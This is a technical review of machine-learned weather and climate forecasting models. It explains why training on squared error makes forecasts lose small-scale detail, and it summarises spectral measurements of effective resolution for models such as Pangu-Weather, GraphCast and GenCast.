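# Generative and deterministic AI models of weather and climate: the loss of small-scale structure and what it means for trusting them

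## Learned weather models and how fine detail is measured

A learned weather model is a neural network that steps the atmosphere forward in time after training on decades of past weather. The best of these models now match or beat the leading physics-based forecasts on standard scores, using a small fraction of the computing power. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the usual benchmark, has run its own learned models alongside its physics-based one since 2025. However, many learned models produce smoother maps the further ahead they forecast, so fronts blur and storms lose their strong cores. Newer generative models produce many possible forecasts, where older ones give a single best guess, and each forecast keeps its fine detail. Judging whether that detail can be trusted is harder than judging whether it looks right, and requires a few tools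 from forecasting practice and the study of turbulence.

### Physics-based forecasts and ERA5

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present temperature, wind, humidity and pressure on a three-dimensional grid. Instruments cover the globe unevenly, so forecasting centres make this estimate by combining the newest observations with a short earlier forecast. This step is called data assimilation, and its result is called an analysis. A computer then solves the equations of fluid motion and heat in short time steps until it reaches the target date. Approximate formulas called parameterizations represent cloud physics, radiation and other processes that the grid cannot resolve. The calculation takes a lot of computing power. According to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that many developers use to compare models, a 15-day run of ECMWF's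 model at a grid spacing of about 9 km takes roughly 50 minutes on 64 computing nodes with 128 processor cores each.

Most learned models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. To make it, ECMWF runs one fixed version of its model, the one it used for forecasting in 2016, from 1940 onward and corrects it every 12 hours with the observations of the time. This produces an hourly history of the global atmosphere without gaps, though it is still a model simulation. ERA5 is good for pressure, temperature and wind well above the ground but poor for rain, because the corrections do not use rainfall measurements directly. Its rain totals often differ widely from what rain gauges record.

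ERA5 also gives a small advantage to models that start from it. Its midnight analysis uses observations made up to nine hours later, while a live forecast can use only those made up to three hours later. The error of GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, differed by at most 5% between start times with the longer and shorter windows of later observations. Rasp and colleagues also found that GraphCast and another learned model, Pangu-Weather, had very similar scores when they started from live analyses instead of ERA5, so their good results do not depend on this advantage.

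### Training and rollout

A learned model replaces the equation solver. It is trained on pairs of atmospheric states from the reanalysis, the second a few hours after the first. In the version of GraphCast that the US weather agency NOAA runs experimentally, a state consists of six variables at each of 13 heights plus five at the surface, on a 0.25° grid, or about 86 million numbers (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025, *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*). The network takes in two successive states and estimates the next. A loss function reduces the difference between the estimate and the reanalysis to one number, and training adjusts the network's weights (37 million in GraphCast) to lower that number over many examples. For most models that return one forecast, the loss is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences over all grid points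 and variables.

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the finished model as

$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t, x_{t-\Delta t}, \dots)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time step, $f_\theta$ is the network with its weights $\theta$, and the hat marks a forecast. The network supplies only the change from one state to the next. To look further ahead, the forecaster feeds the output back in as the new input, and 40 such steps of six hours make a ten-day forecast. This is the rollout. Errors build up along the way, so developers often add a second phase of training on chains of steps, up to 12 steps or three days for GraphCast. A finished GraphCast forecast takes about a minute on a single chip.

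This loop does not use the equations of motion, but physics-based modelling still supplies the reanalysis and, in nearly all systems so far, the starting state.

### One forecast, many forecasts, and climate

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that mid-latitude weather can be predicted at most around 15 days ahead, and in practice forecasters reach about 10. Forecasting centres therefore run ensembles. ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, has 50 members with slightly different starting states and physics, plus one unperturbed control run. Most studies also compare against HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. ECMWF has since made HRES identical to the control run and, in its 2026 model upgrade, dropped the separate name.

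The ensemble mean, the average of all members, scores well on average error but does not show weather that could occur. Rasp and colleagues show this with Hurricane Laura in 2020, where the ENS mean missed both the strength and the position of the storm because it averaged several different tracks. Training on squared error pushes a deterministic learned model toward the same kind of average. A probabilistic model draws each member at random from a learned distribution of next states.

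Climate simulations can use the same machinery as weather forecasts, but for a different purpose. A forecast predicts the state of the atmosphere on a particular day, while a climate simulation runs for decades to estimate statistics, such as how often heat waves occur under more carbon dioxide. Kitsios (2024), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, gives three reasons why success at forecasting does not carry over. First, ocean, land and sea ice can be treated as fixed for a couple of weeks but not for decades. Second, today's weather is crucial to a forecast but irrelevant to a climate projection, which depends far more on future emissions. Third, there is little training data on the slow processes that drive climate. Beucler and colleagues add that some of the conditions to be simulated do not yet appear in any record.

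### The main models

Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It was the first learned model to slightly outperform ECMWF's leading forecast, according to Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*. GraphCast is a graph neural network, which passes information between points on several nested meshes laid over the globe. FourCastNet, from a group led by Nvidia, does its main computation on waves rather than on grid points. Aurora, from Microsoft, is much larger, with 1.3 billion weights, and is trained on a mixture of forecasts, analyses and climate simulations before being fine-tuned for a particular task. AIFS is ECMWF's model, and its single-forecast version, AIFS Single, has been operational since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model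 AIFS* (2025). NeuralGCM, from Google, is a hybrid in which a conventional solver computes the large-scale flow and a neural network replaces the parameterizations. It has a deterministic version with a 0.7° grid and an ensemble version with a 1.4° grid.

Three others are probabilistic from the start. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, a relative of AI image generators, that refines random noise into a possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. AIFS ENS, the ensemble version of AIFS, joined ECMWF's daily operations on 1 July 2025 with 51 forecasts per run (ECMWF, 2025). Google introduced WeatherNext 2 in November 2025 (*WeatherNext 2*, 2025). Like AIFS ENS, it produces an ensemble by turning the current state and some random numbers directly into forecasts, with no gradual refinement. Its successor, WeatherNext 3, came out in August 2026. Google describes it as producing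 surface maps on a 0.1° grid, and on a 0.05° grid (about 5 km) for the variables that weather stations measure.

A model's training objective and whether it produces one forecast or many often affect its output more than its network type does. Beucler and colleagues cite design studies in which no single network type accounts for forecast skill once the network is flexible enough and the training is well tuned.

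### Scoring a forecast

The commonest score is the root mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} w_i\,(f_i - o_i)^2}$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast and $o_i$ the reference value at one grid point on one date, $N$ is the number of such pairs, and $w_i$ is a weight that stops the crowded grid points near the poles from counting too much. Lower is better. WeatherBench 2 first averages every forecast onto a 1.5° grid, with points roughly 170 km apart at the equator, so that coarse and fine models compete on equal terms. This follows the practice of the World Meteorological Organization. It also means that the standard headline scores contain almost no information about detail finer than a few hundred kilometres.

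A first check on an ensemble is its spread-skill ratio. The spread is the typical distance of the members from their mean (the square root of their average variance), and the skill is the RMSE of that mean. If the real outcome behaves like one more draw from the ensemble, the ratio should be 1. A ratio below 1 means the members are too close together and the forecast is overconfident. Even when the global ratio is 1, the forecast can be overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others.

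The continuous ranked probability score grades the whole forecast distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

Here $y$ is what happened, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, the vertical bars denote absolute value, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all draws. The first term grows as the members move away from the outcome. The second, which is subtracted, grows as the members spread apart. Suppose the wind in some town will reach either 10 or 20 metres per second, with equal chances. An ensemble with half its members on each value scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 whichever happens. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error, and any single value from 10 to 20 scores 5 on average. Forecasting the true distribution gives the lowest expected CRPS.

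All of these scores treat each grid point and each variable separately. Shuffling a good ensemble's values among its members, independently at every grid point, leaves the ensemble mean, the spread and the CRPS unchanged but turns every individual map into speckle. An ensemble can therefore have a good CRPS even if its members look nothing like weather, so the texture of a map has to be measured separately.

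### Power spectra and effective resolution

That measure is the power spectrum. Follow a line of latitude round the globe and plot the wind along it. The jagged curve is a sum of smooth waves of different lengths, and the power spectrum gives the share of the variability at each wavelength. The largest meanders of the jet stream lie near 10,000 km. A winter storm belongs to wavelengths around 1,000 km, its fronts to a few hundred or less, and a thunderstorm to less than 10 km. Researchers usually label the waves by wavenumber $k$, roughly the number of waves that fit round the Earth, so that wavenumber 100 corresponds to about 400 km. For wind, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, compute the kinetic energy at wavenumber $k$ as

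$$E(k) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m=-k}^{k}\left(|\hat{u}_{k,m}|^2 + |\hat{v}_{k,m}|^2\right)$$

where $\hat{u}_{k,m}$ and $\hat{v}_{k,m}$ are the amplitudes of the eastward and northward wind in each wave pattern, and $m$ counts the patterns that share the same overall scale.

In the real atmosphere, this energy falls off in two stages as wavelength decreases. Instruments on commercial airliners in the late 1970s recorded a spectrum proportional to $k^{-3}$ at long wavelengths and to $k^{-5/3}$ at short ones. Halving the wavelength cuts the energy to an eighth in the steep range and to about a third in the shallow range. The slope changes gradually, so estimates of the transition wavelength differ. Selz and Craig put it at 400 km, while *Recent Developments in Understanding Two-dimensional Turbulence and the Nastrom-Gage Spectrum* places it between 600 and 800 km. A forecast that continues the steep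 slope into the mesoscale has too little variability there.

Physicists still disagree about what causes the bend. The usual explanation is that different kinds of motion dominate at different scales. DeWitt and Garrett (2025) dispute this in *Global sonde datasets do not support a mesoscale transition*, using measurements from weather balloons and from instruments dropped by aircraft. Between 200 and 1,800 km they found a horizontal exponent equivalent to a slope of about −1.8, far from −3, and they argue for a single kind of turbulence at all scales. Both explanations predict a bend along surfaces of constant pressure, where weather models usually report their winds, so comparing a model's spectrum with a reference on the same surface is sound under either one.

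The spectrum also shows why grid spacing is a poor guide to detail. A grid cannot hold a wave shorter than two grid lengths, and the shortest waves that models represent realistically are much longer than that. Physics-based models damp the finest waves to keep the calculation stable, and they only approximate processes smaller than the grid spacing. Their spectra typically drop below the observed one at wavelengths shorter than about seven grid lengths, a rule of thumb that *Wind kinetic energy climatology and effective resolution for the ERA5 reanalysis* (Bolgiani, Calvo-Sancho and colleagues, 2022) takes from earlier work. The wavelength where the drop begins is called the effective resolution.

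ECMWF computes ERA5 at 31 km and distributes it at 0.25°, about 28 km, so the rule implies realistic winds down to about 260 km. Bolgiani and colleagues found that ERA5's spectrum departs from observations at much larger scales, 500 to 600 km in the northern mid-latitudes and 1,000 km or more in the tropics and near the pole, with no $k^{-5/3}$ range. They suspect that regridding, among other steps, is a cause. A learned model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would inherit this smoothness, and a comparison against ERA5 would not reveal it.

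For learned models, researchers usually divide the forecast's energy at each wavenumber by that of the reference and find the wavelength where the ratio falls below a chosen threshold. Kasteleyn and colleagues require the ratio to stay below 50% for five wavenumbers in a row, while Subich and colleagues use a threshold of 75%, which they call somewhat arbitrary. The 75% threshold gives a coarser effective resolution for the same forecast, so effective resolutions from different papers are not directly comparable.

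A spectrum measures how strong the waves are at each wavelength, but not where their crests lie. Random noise with the right amplitudes would match the true spectrum, which is why Rasp and colleagues call a matching spectrum necessary but not sufficient for realism. Coherence, the correlation between forecast and truth at a given wavelength, measures how well the waves line up. A forecast with the right amount of energy but almost no coherence at 200 km will show convincing small storms in the wrong places.

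### Why users need the detail

A smooth forecast is good enough for much everyday use, but not for predicting the strength of a tropical cyclone. Currents of air thousands of kilometres across steer a cyclone, so a smooth model can predict its track well. The cyclone itself is much smaller, so smoothing can weaken it. Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km five days ahead but made it far too weak. People deciding on an evacuation need to know the strength and extent of the winds as well as the track. Local wind gusts and mountain rainfall pose the same problem because a grid of 25 to 30 km may capture the conditions that produce them and still miss the peak values. Regional forecasts use the global forecast for the weather at their edges, and data assimilation uses a short forecast as its first guess, so errors from an overly smooth forecast carry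 over into both.

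## Why squared-error training produces smooth forecasts

Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B tomorrow with equal probability, and today's weather doesn't determine which. The storm has a strength of 1 in the town it hits and 0 in the other. Forecasting a full storm at A gives no error if the storm hits A and a squared error of 1 in each town if it hits B, so the average total is 1. Forecasting no storm in either town also gives a total of 1. Forecasting half a storm in both towns gives the lowest total, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, because the forecast is wrong by 0.5 in each town wherever the storm goes.

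So the forecast with the lowest expected error describes weather that cannot happen. Meteorologists call the error from a misplaced storm the double penalty, because it counts once where the storm occurred but was not forecast, and again where it was forecast but did not occur. The double penalty was first a nuisance in comparing physics-based models, since finer models have more features to misplace. Subich and colleagues explain that it matters more for learned models because squared error is also their training objective, so training adjusts the weights until the network produces half-strength storms.

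The chances need not be equal. For any uncertain quantity $y$ and any single forecast $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-y)^2\right] = (x-\mathbb{E}[y])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

The last term, the variance of the outcomes, does not depend on the forecast, so the best $x$ is the mean of $y$. For a weather model, this is the conditional mean, the average of all the states that could follow from the starting state. Even a network with unlimited data and perfect training would return this average.

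Some developers, such as Huawei with Pangu-Weather, train on absolute error instead. The best forecast is then the median of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to hit any one of three towns, each town will probably be missed, so the median storm strength is zero at all three and the forecast shows no storm. When the outcomes are spread evenly around their mean, the median equals the mean, so both losses smooth the forecast equally. Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast was still much too smooth after further training on absolute error, though moderately sharper than with squared error at wavelengths of 250 to 1,250 km.

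### How far to damp a forecast

Most weather is partly predictable, and the best strength for a forecast depends on how predictable it is. Subich and colleagues derive the rule for a single variable. Scale the truth $Y$ so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1, and let the forecast $X$ have mean 0, standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-Y)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY] = \sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho$$

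For a given correlation $\rho$, the derivative of the error with respect to $\sigma$ is $2\sigma - 2\rho$, so the error is lowest at $\sigma = \rho$, where it equals $1-\rho^2$. To minimize the error, a forecast that correlates with the truth at 0.6 should therefore have swings only 60% as large as the natural ones. The table compares this forecast with three alternatives.

| Forecast | Standard deviation | Correlation with truth | Expected squared error |
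|---|---|---|---|
| Damped to $\sigma = \rho$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Same forecast, rescaled to full strength | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Long-term average, every day | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| Random draw from the true distribution of outcomes | 1 | 0.36 | 1.28 |

In this example, the starting state determines 0.36 of the truth's variance and leaves 0.64 undetermined. The random draw in the last row has the correct predictable part but an independent version of the rest, so its difference from the truth has a variance of 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. A perfect simulation of the atmosphere would behave like this draw, with exactly the right statistics but a larger squared error than a forecast that gives the long-term average every day.

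The random draw's RMSE is $\sqrt{2}$ times the damped forecast's, since their mean squared errors are 1.28 and 0.64. Cecil Leith derived this factor in 1974. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites it as the ratio of a perfect single forecast's RMSE to that of a perfect ensemble's mean, and concludes that reducing a forecast's variance can trivially improve its RMSE. HRES, a single run, resembles the random draw, while a model trained on squared error aims at the damped forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring one against the other is not a like-for-like comparison, and that a learned model's muted extremes follow from its training target and need not make it a poor model.

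### The same rule at every wavelength

The squared error of a whole map is the sum of the squared errors of its separate waves. Subich and colleagues use this to write the loss for a forecast $x$ and truth $y$ as

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y) = \sum_k \left[\mathrm{PSD}_k(x) + \mathrm{PSD}_k(y) - 2\sqrt{\mathrm{PSD}_k(x)\,\mathrm{PSD}_k(y)}\;\mathrm{Coh}_k(x,y)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{PSD}_k$, the power spectral density, is the energy at wavenumber $k$, and $\mathrm{Coh}_k$ is the coherence at that wavenumber. The three terms correspond to $\sigma^2$, 1 and $2\sigma\rho$ in the single-variable formula. The error is lowest when

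$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PSD}_k(x)}{\mathrm{PSD}_k(y)}} = \mathrm{Coh}_k(x,y)$$

so the amplitude of each wave should shrink to match its coherence. Energy is the square of amplitude, and a coherence of 0.6 leaves 36% of the energy. The thresholds for effective resolution can be read the same way. In a model that follows the rule exactly, energy falls below 75% where coherence falls below 0.87, and below 50% where coherence falls below 0.71.

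Short waves become unpredictable sooner than long ones, so the rule removes only the finest detail at one day ahead and damps longer wavelengths with each further day. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) prove that, for an ideal model trained with squared error, the energy missing at each wavenumber equals the variance that the starting state leaves undetermined there. In the worked example, the damped forecast has 0.36 of the energy, and the missing 0.64 is also its squared error.

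Garg and colleagues also calculate what a misplaced wave costs at different scales. If a wave of amplitude $A$ and length $\lambda$ is shifted by a distance $d$, its mean squared error is

$$A^2\left[1-\cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

Shifting a wave of amplitude $A$ by 50 km gives a mean squared error of $A^2$ if the wave is 200 km long, about 1,300 times the error if it is 8,000 km long. (Garg and colleagues give a ratio of 1,600, from an approximation that is accurate only for small shifts.) Omitting the wave gives an error of $A^2/2$, so a wave at full strength scores worse than no wave once it is out of place by more than a sixth of its length. That limit is about 170 km for a 1,000 km storm system but only 33 km for a 200 km rain band, and few forecasts several days ahead can place a rain band that accurately.

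### The lead times in the loss

The rule above applies to one forecast at one lead time, but a learned model takes many successive steps. The smoothness of its five-day forecast depends on which lead times the developers included in the loss. In *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models*, Selz, Allen and colleagues (2026) find that a perfectly trained network would return something close to the average of the possible outcomes, taken over the lead times its loss covers.

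The poster *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models* outlines the argument. Each starting state leads to a distribution of possible later states, and training on squared error drives the network toward the mean of that distribution. When the starting state does not determine a wave's position, the wave's crests fall in different places in different outcomes, so they cancel in the average.

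If training covers a single six-hour step, the loss contains only errors at six hours. Nearly everything except the finest detail is still predictable then, so the mean of the possible outcomes is almost as sharp as real weather. A five-day forecast repeats this step 20 times and may develop a 300 km feature whose position nobody could predict five days ahead. Nothing in the loss trained the network to remove such features. If training covers 12 steps, the loss also contains errors at 72 hours, which the network can reduce by damping these features as the forecast proceeds. Developers use longer rollouts in training to improve accuracy at long lead times, but they also make forecasts smoother.

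Forecasts became smoother during training in two studies of GraphCast. Subich and colleagues tracked temperature waves about 400 km long, some 1.5 km above the ground, throughout the training of a 1° version. As the rollout was extended one step at a time from 6 to 72 hours, forecasts for the longer lead times became smoother. In *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, Subich (2024) retrained GraphCast on Canadian data and found that fine-scale structure faded as training went on, while coherence improved.

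A forecast can agree better with the truth after losing detail. In the table above, the random draw has a correlation of 0.36 with the truth, and removing its random part leaves the conditional mean, which has a correlation of 0.6. Extended training has a similar effect on detail whose position the model cannot predict.

A physics-based ensemble provides an independent check on the theory because its members approximate the distribution of possible outcomes, and their mean approximates the ideal forecast under squared error. Selz and colleagues compared ECMWF's ensemble and single forecasts with GraphCast, GenCast, two versions of Aurora and all four Pangu-Weather networks. Pangu-Weather is well suited to this comparison because Huawei trained separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours on the same data. Selz and colleagues say their results demonstrate both the consequences and the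 limitations of the theory, and they claim only that an ideal model approximately follows the mean.

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) compared Pangu-Weather's temperature and wind forecasts from October 2018 to March 2019 with the mean of ECMWF's ensemble and found that they did not match. At 12 to 24 hours, the ensemble mean had almost as much energy as ERA5 at all scales, but Pangu-Weather had already lost much of its energy at wavelengths shorter than about 670 km. At five days, however, Pangu-Weather had more energy than the ensemble mean at the scale of large storms.

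The theory of Selz and colleagues explains the five-day result well. No network in Pangu-Weather trains on errors beyond 24 hours, so training does not push any of them toward the much smoother five-day mean. As expected, Bonavita also saw little further loss of energy after the first day.

The result at 12 to 24 hours is harder to explain. One possibility is that ECMWF's ensemble is too confident at short range, with members so alike that their mean keeps too much detail. Wessel and colleagues found that its spread was only 65 to 70% of its error at short lead times, but this was for temperature near the ground over land, so the figure may not hold for the winds and temperatures higher up that Bonavita examined. The other possibility is that Pangu-Weather had not learned to predict all the predictable fine detail. In the formula of Subich and colleagues, $\rho$ is the correlation that the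 network achieves, so a network that predicts fine scales badly will damp them more than the true conditional mean would.

### Averaged winds are too weak

Averaging also distorts quantities that users calculate from the forecast, such as wind speed. Models predict the eastward wind $u$ and the northward wind $v$ separately, and the speed is $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$. In an example from an ECMWF support page, the wind blows at 10 m/s from the west for half a month and from the east for the other half. Both average components are zero, but the average speed is 10 m/s.

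When the outcome is uncertain, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possibilities, which can have a weaker wind than any of them. For example, a front may be due around noon, with the noon wind equally likely to be 20 m/s from the south-west if the front is late or 20 m/s from the north-west if it is early. Averaging $u$ and $v$ over the two cases gives a west wind of 14 m/s, which is 30% too slow in either case. Because the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, the forecast implies only about a third of the true power.

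In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in GraphCast. Its two near-surface wind components had very little bias, even less than those of ENS, but its wind speeds were clearly too low, increasingly so at longer lead times. GenCast, which samples possible outcomes instead of averaging them, had almost no bias in either the components or the speed.

In the front example, a network that knew the relationship between $u$ and $v$ perfectly would still return the 14 m/s wind if it were trained on squared error in each component. Rasp and colleagues take biased wind speeds as a sign that learned models have trouble learning how variables are related, but the example suggests that the bias can occur without any such difficulty. In *FastNet*, a study of a learned model from the UK Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025)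 attribute the slow bias to the loss and change the loss to score speed and direction separately.

### Other proposed causes

Averaging over uncertainty cannot be the whole story, as the damping in Pangu-Weather's 12-hour forecasts suggests. A second cause is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit large, smooth patterns long before fine ones. One mathematical account treats the error as a sum of patterns that each shrink at their own rate during training:

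$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

where $e_i$ is the error in pattern $i$, $t$ is training time and $\lambda_i$ depends on the network and the data. A pattern with a rate ten times smaller takes ten times as long to learn, and the slow patterns tend to be the fine ones. This description is exact only in an idealized limit of very wide networks.

*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) studies the effect on the Poisson equation, a standard physics equation with exactly one solution for each input. The conditional mean is therefore the exact solution, and any missing detail must come from the learning process. In weather forecasting, uncertainty and slow learning both remove fine detail, and a spectrum alone cannot show how much each one removed.

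Weather data probably slow the learning of fine scales further. Where energy falls off as $k^{-3}$, waves at wavenumber 100 have a thousandth of the energy of waves at wavenumber 10, so failing to predict them at all hardly changes the loss. Dunstan and colleagues note that errors at wavenumbers above about 50 therefore have little influence on training. While the 1° GraphCast was training, the amplitude of 400 km waves dropped early and then recovered slowly and only in part, closely following their coherence. Subich and colleagues conclude that networks learn to smooth fine scales faster than they learn to predict them. On this account, slow learning keeps the coherence low, and squared error then sets the amplitude to match.

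Some developers suspect that the network's design contributes to the smoothing. Many learned models compute on a coarser grid than the one used for their inputs and outputs. FastNet takes in data at about 1° and does its main calculation on a mesh with points about 2° apart. According to Beucler and colleagues, AIFS reduces and then restores the resolution inside the network, and FourCastNet discards the shortest waves. They compare such models to filters that let only long waves through, but they also see a benefit, since the filtering helps keep long rollouts stable. Long time steps have a similar effect because a model that jumps 6 or 12 hours at a time cannot follow the fastest processes.

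Garg and colleagues argue that network capacity does not limit today's models. They derive a bound on the error of different network types in representing a field on the sphere, and the bound shrinks at the same rate for all of them as the number of grid points grows. However, the bound contains an unspecified constant, and it covers only representing a field, which is easier than predicting how the field will change. Their better evidence is that the one-day forecasts of most of the models they ran had spectra close to ERA5's at wavelengths down to about 270 km.

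A coarse internal grid does affect forecasts, though not always as expected. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) reports that, in regional forecasts at a much finer scale, the model trained on squared error lost energy at short wavelengths but had too much at wavelengths tied to the spacing of its internal mesh, most clearly for rain. Training data may also matter. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the unrealistically slow growth of tiny errors in learned models more to coarse data than to averaging.

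### Predictions that measurements can test

If squared error is the main cause, the amplitude ratio should equal the coherence at every wavelength. This is a stricter test than checking for a loss of energy at short wavelengths, which almost any of the proposed causes would produce. A ratio below the coherence means the model has smoothed more than its skill warrants. A ratio above it means the forecast contains more detail than it can place correctly, as expected from a model run far beyond the lead times it was trained on.

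A conditional mean also cannot have more energy than the truth at any wavelength, because averaging never adds variability. The excess energy at mesh wavelengths must therefore come from something other than averaging.

The loss of detail should depend more on predictability than on scale. Much of the fine structure in near-surface temperature is predictable because it comes from hills and coastlines, which do not move. Subich and colleagues found very little smoothing of this variable even in the original GraphCast, which receives land elevation as an input. The regional model likewise lost little fine-scale energy in temperature and much more in wind and rain. A limit on resolution alone would have blurred all three, though temperature may also have kept its detail because a network can easily copy a fixed map of hills.

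Finally, smoothing should depend much more on the loss function than on the type of network. Garg and colleagues ran ten models and found that all seven trained with a pointwise loss lost fine-scale energy by day five, despite having very different designs. They list Pangu-Weather as trained on squared error, but it was trained on absolute error, which should also smooth forecasts. The three models with probabilistic losses kept their fine-scale energy, but they also take random numbers as input and produce many forecasts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Subich and colleagues isolated it by retraining GraphCast, with its network unchanged, on a version of squared error that scores amplitude and coherence separately. This restored most of the missing energy.

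## Measurements of lost detail in deterministic models

Bonavita also used the Pangu-Weather forecasts from the ensemble-mean comparison to make an early estimate of a learned model's effective resolution. Bonavita put them on the same 0.25° grid as ERA5 and ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Pangu-Weather's energy began to fall below ERA5's at wavenumbers 60 to 80, or wavelengths of about 500 to 700 km. Bonavita concluded that this range describes the model's real resolution better than its 28 km grid spacing does.

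Grid spacing alone doesn't explain the loss of small-scale detail. Bonavita found that forecasts from the older 31 km version of ECMWF's model, which produced ERA5, had spectra almost indistinguishable from ERA5's.

The loss is easy to miss on an ordinary weather map. In Bonavita's example, three-day pressure forecasts from Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's model look much the same, with slightly smoother contours in Pangu-Weather. The difference is clear in small, intense storms, which are stronger when their central pressure is lower. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather forecast a central pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri of July 2023, and ECMWF's model forecast 957 hPa. The storm reached 944 hPa.

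WeatherBench 2 extended the comparison to several learned models. Rasp and colleagues computed spectra for 2020 along circles of latitude between 30° and 60° in both hemispheres. Between six hours and three days ahead, the learned models lost much of their fine-scale variability in wind, humidity and rain. The spectra of most learned models then stayed steady, while the mean of ECMWF's ensemble kept losing energy, first at short wavelengths and then at longer ones. The HRES spectra hardly changed with lead time. Rasp and colleagues point out that the training losses of the learned models covered lead times of 24 to 72 hours, so training did not favour further smoothing.

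Later measurements on the same year's forecasts support this for Pangu-Weather but not for GraphCast. Kasteleyn and colleagues put Pangu-Weather's effective resolution at 507 km five days ahead and 520 km ten days ahead. GraphCast's went from 328 km at 12 hours to 931 km at five days and 1,251 km at ten, long after the end of its three-day training window. Such a slow loss of detail is hard to see in the WeatherBench 2 spectra because they are plotted on an axis that covers many orders of magnitude. GraphCast's continued loss of detail doesn't contradict the theory of Selz and colleagues, which describes the lead times included in the training loss. Beyond those lead times, GraphCast keeps applying a step that has learned to damp uncertain detail, and the damping can add up.

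### Comparisons with physics-based models

Comparing a learned model with an equally smooth physics-based model makes its effective resolution easier to picture. As groundwork for experiments on how tiny disturbances grow, Selz and Craig ran six learned models and the German physics-based model ICON, all starting from 26 June 2021. They ran ICON with grid spacings of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km. They computed the kinetic energy of the wind about 9 km above the ground, averaged it over forecast hours 48 to 72, and divided it by the energy in the control run of ECMWF's ensemble.

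FourCastNet was the smoothest, with too little energy already at 2,000 km and a steep drop below 1,000 km. Most of the other learned models departed from the control run between 1,000 and 500 km. GenCast, the only generative model in the group, kept its energy at scales as small as about 300 km. The 20 km version of ICON was close to the control run, and the 40 km version was still much sharper than most learned models. Only the 80 km version was about as smooth as the learned models, even though most of those have a 0.25° grid. The rule of seven grid lengths gives 560 km for an 80 km model, which is within the range where the learned models begin to fall short.

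The experiment's main weakness is that it used a single starting date, although the spectra cover the whole globe and so average over many kinds of weather. Selz and Craig attribute the smoothness to a mix of limited network capacity, coarse internal grids and squared-error training, but their spectra cannot separate the effects of the three. GenCast has the same 0.25° grid as most of the other models and learned from the same kinds of data, so its result shows that neither the grid nor the data necessarily makes a learned model lose energy at 500 to 1,000 km.

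A World Meteorological Organization project that collects forecasts from national and international weather centres provides a much larger sample. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, compared 122 ten-day forecasts from 2024 for each model. Six centres supplied learned models, all trained on squared error. On day ten, all six models had clearly too little wind energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 km.

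The two extremes among the six models fit the theory well. The Chinese centre trained its model on errors out to ten days ahead, and the model had too little energy at scales of about 8,000 km and smaller. Its forecasts resembled an ensemble mean and had the lowest temperature error of any model after day seven. The German centre trained its model only on single three-hour steps. That model kept the most energy of the six, but its errors grew faster. It also had a 13 km grid, about half the spacing of the others, and finer training data, so the energy it kept cannot be attributed to the training window alone.

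Three centres also ran a physics-based model while nudging only its longest waves, above 2,000 to 2,500 km, toward a learned forecast. These hybrids had nearly as much mesoscale energy as the physics-based models alone. In two of them, the temperature error was 0.1 to 0.2 K larger than in the learned forecast that guided them, and McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute this to the restored detail. The hybrids still lost some energy near the shortest nudged wavelengths, where the learned forecasts already had too little by day ten.

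Regional results are similar. *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation over the South Asian monsoon, found that GenCast's near-surface wind energy was almost identical to ERA5's at all scales, while nearly all the other models had too little over a range of wavelengths, even at short lead times. All the models agreed closely with ERA5 on temperature near the ground. The shortfall in wind energy at short lead times adds to the evidence from Bonavita's comparison with the ensemble mean that learned models damp some detail that is still predictable.

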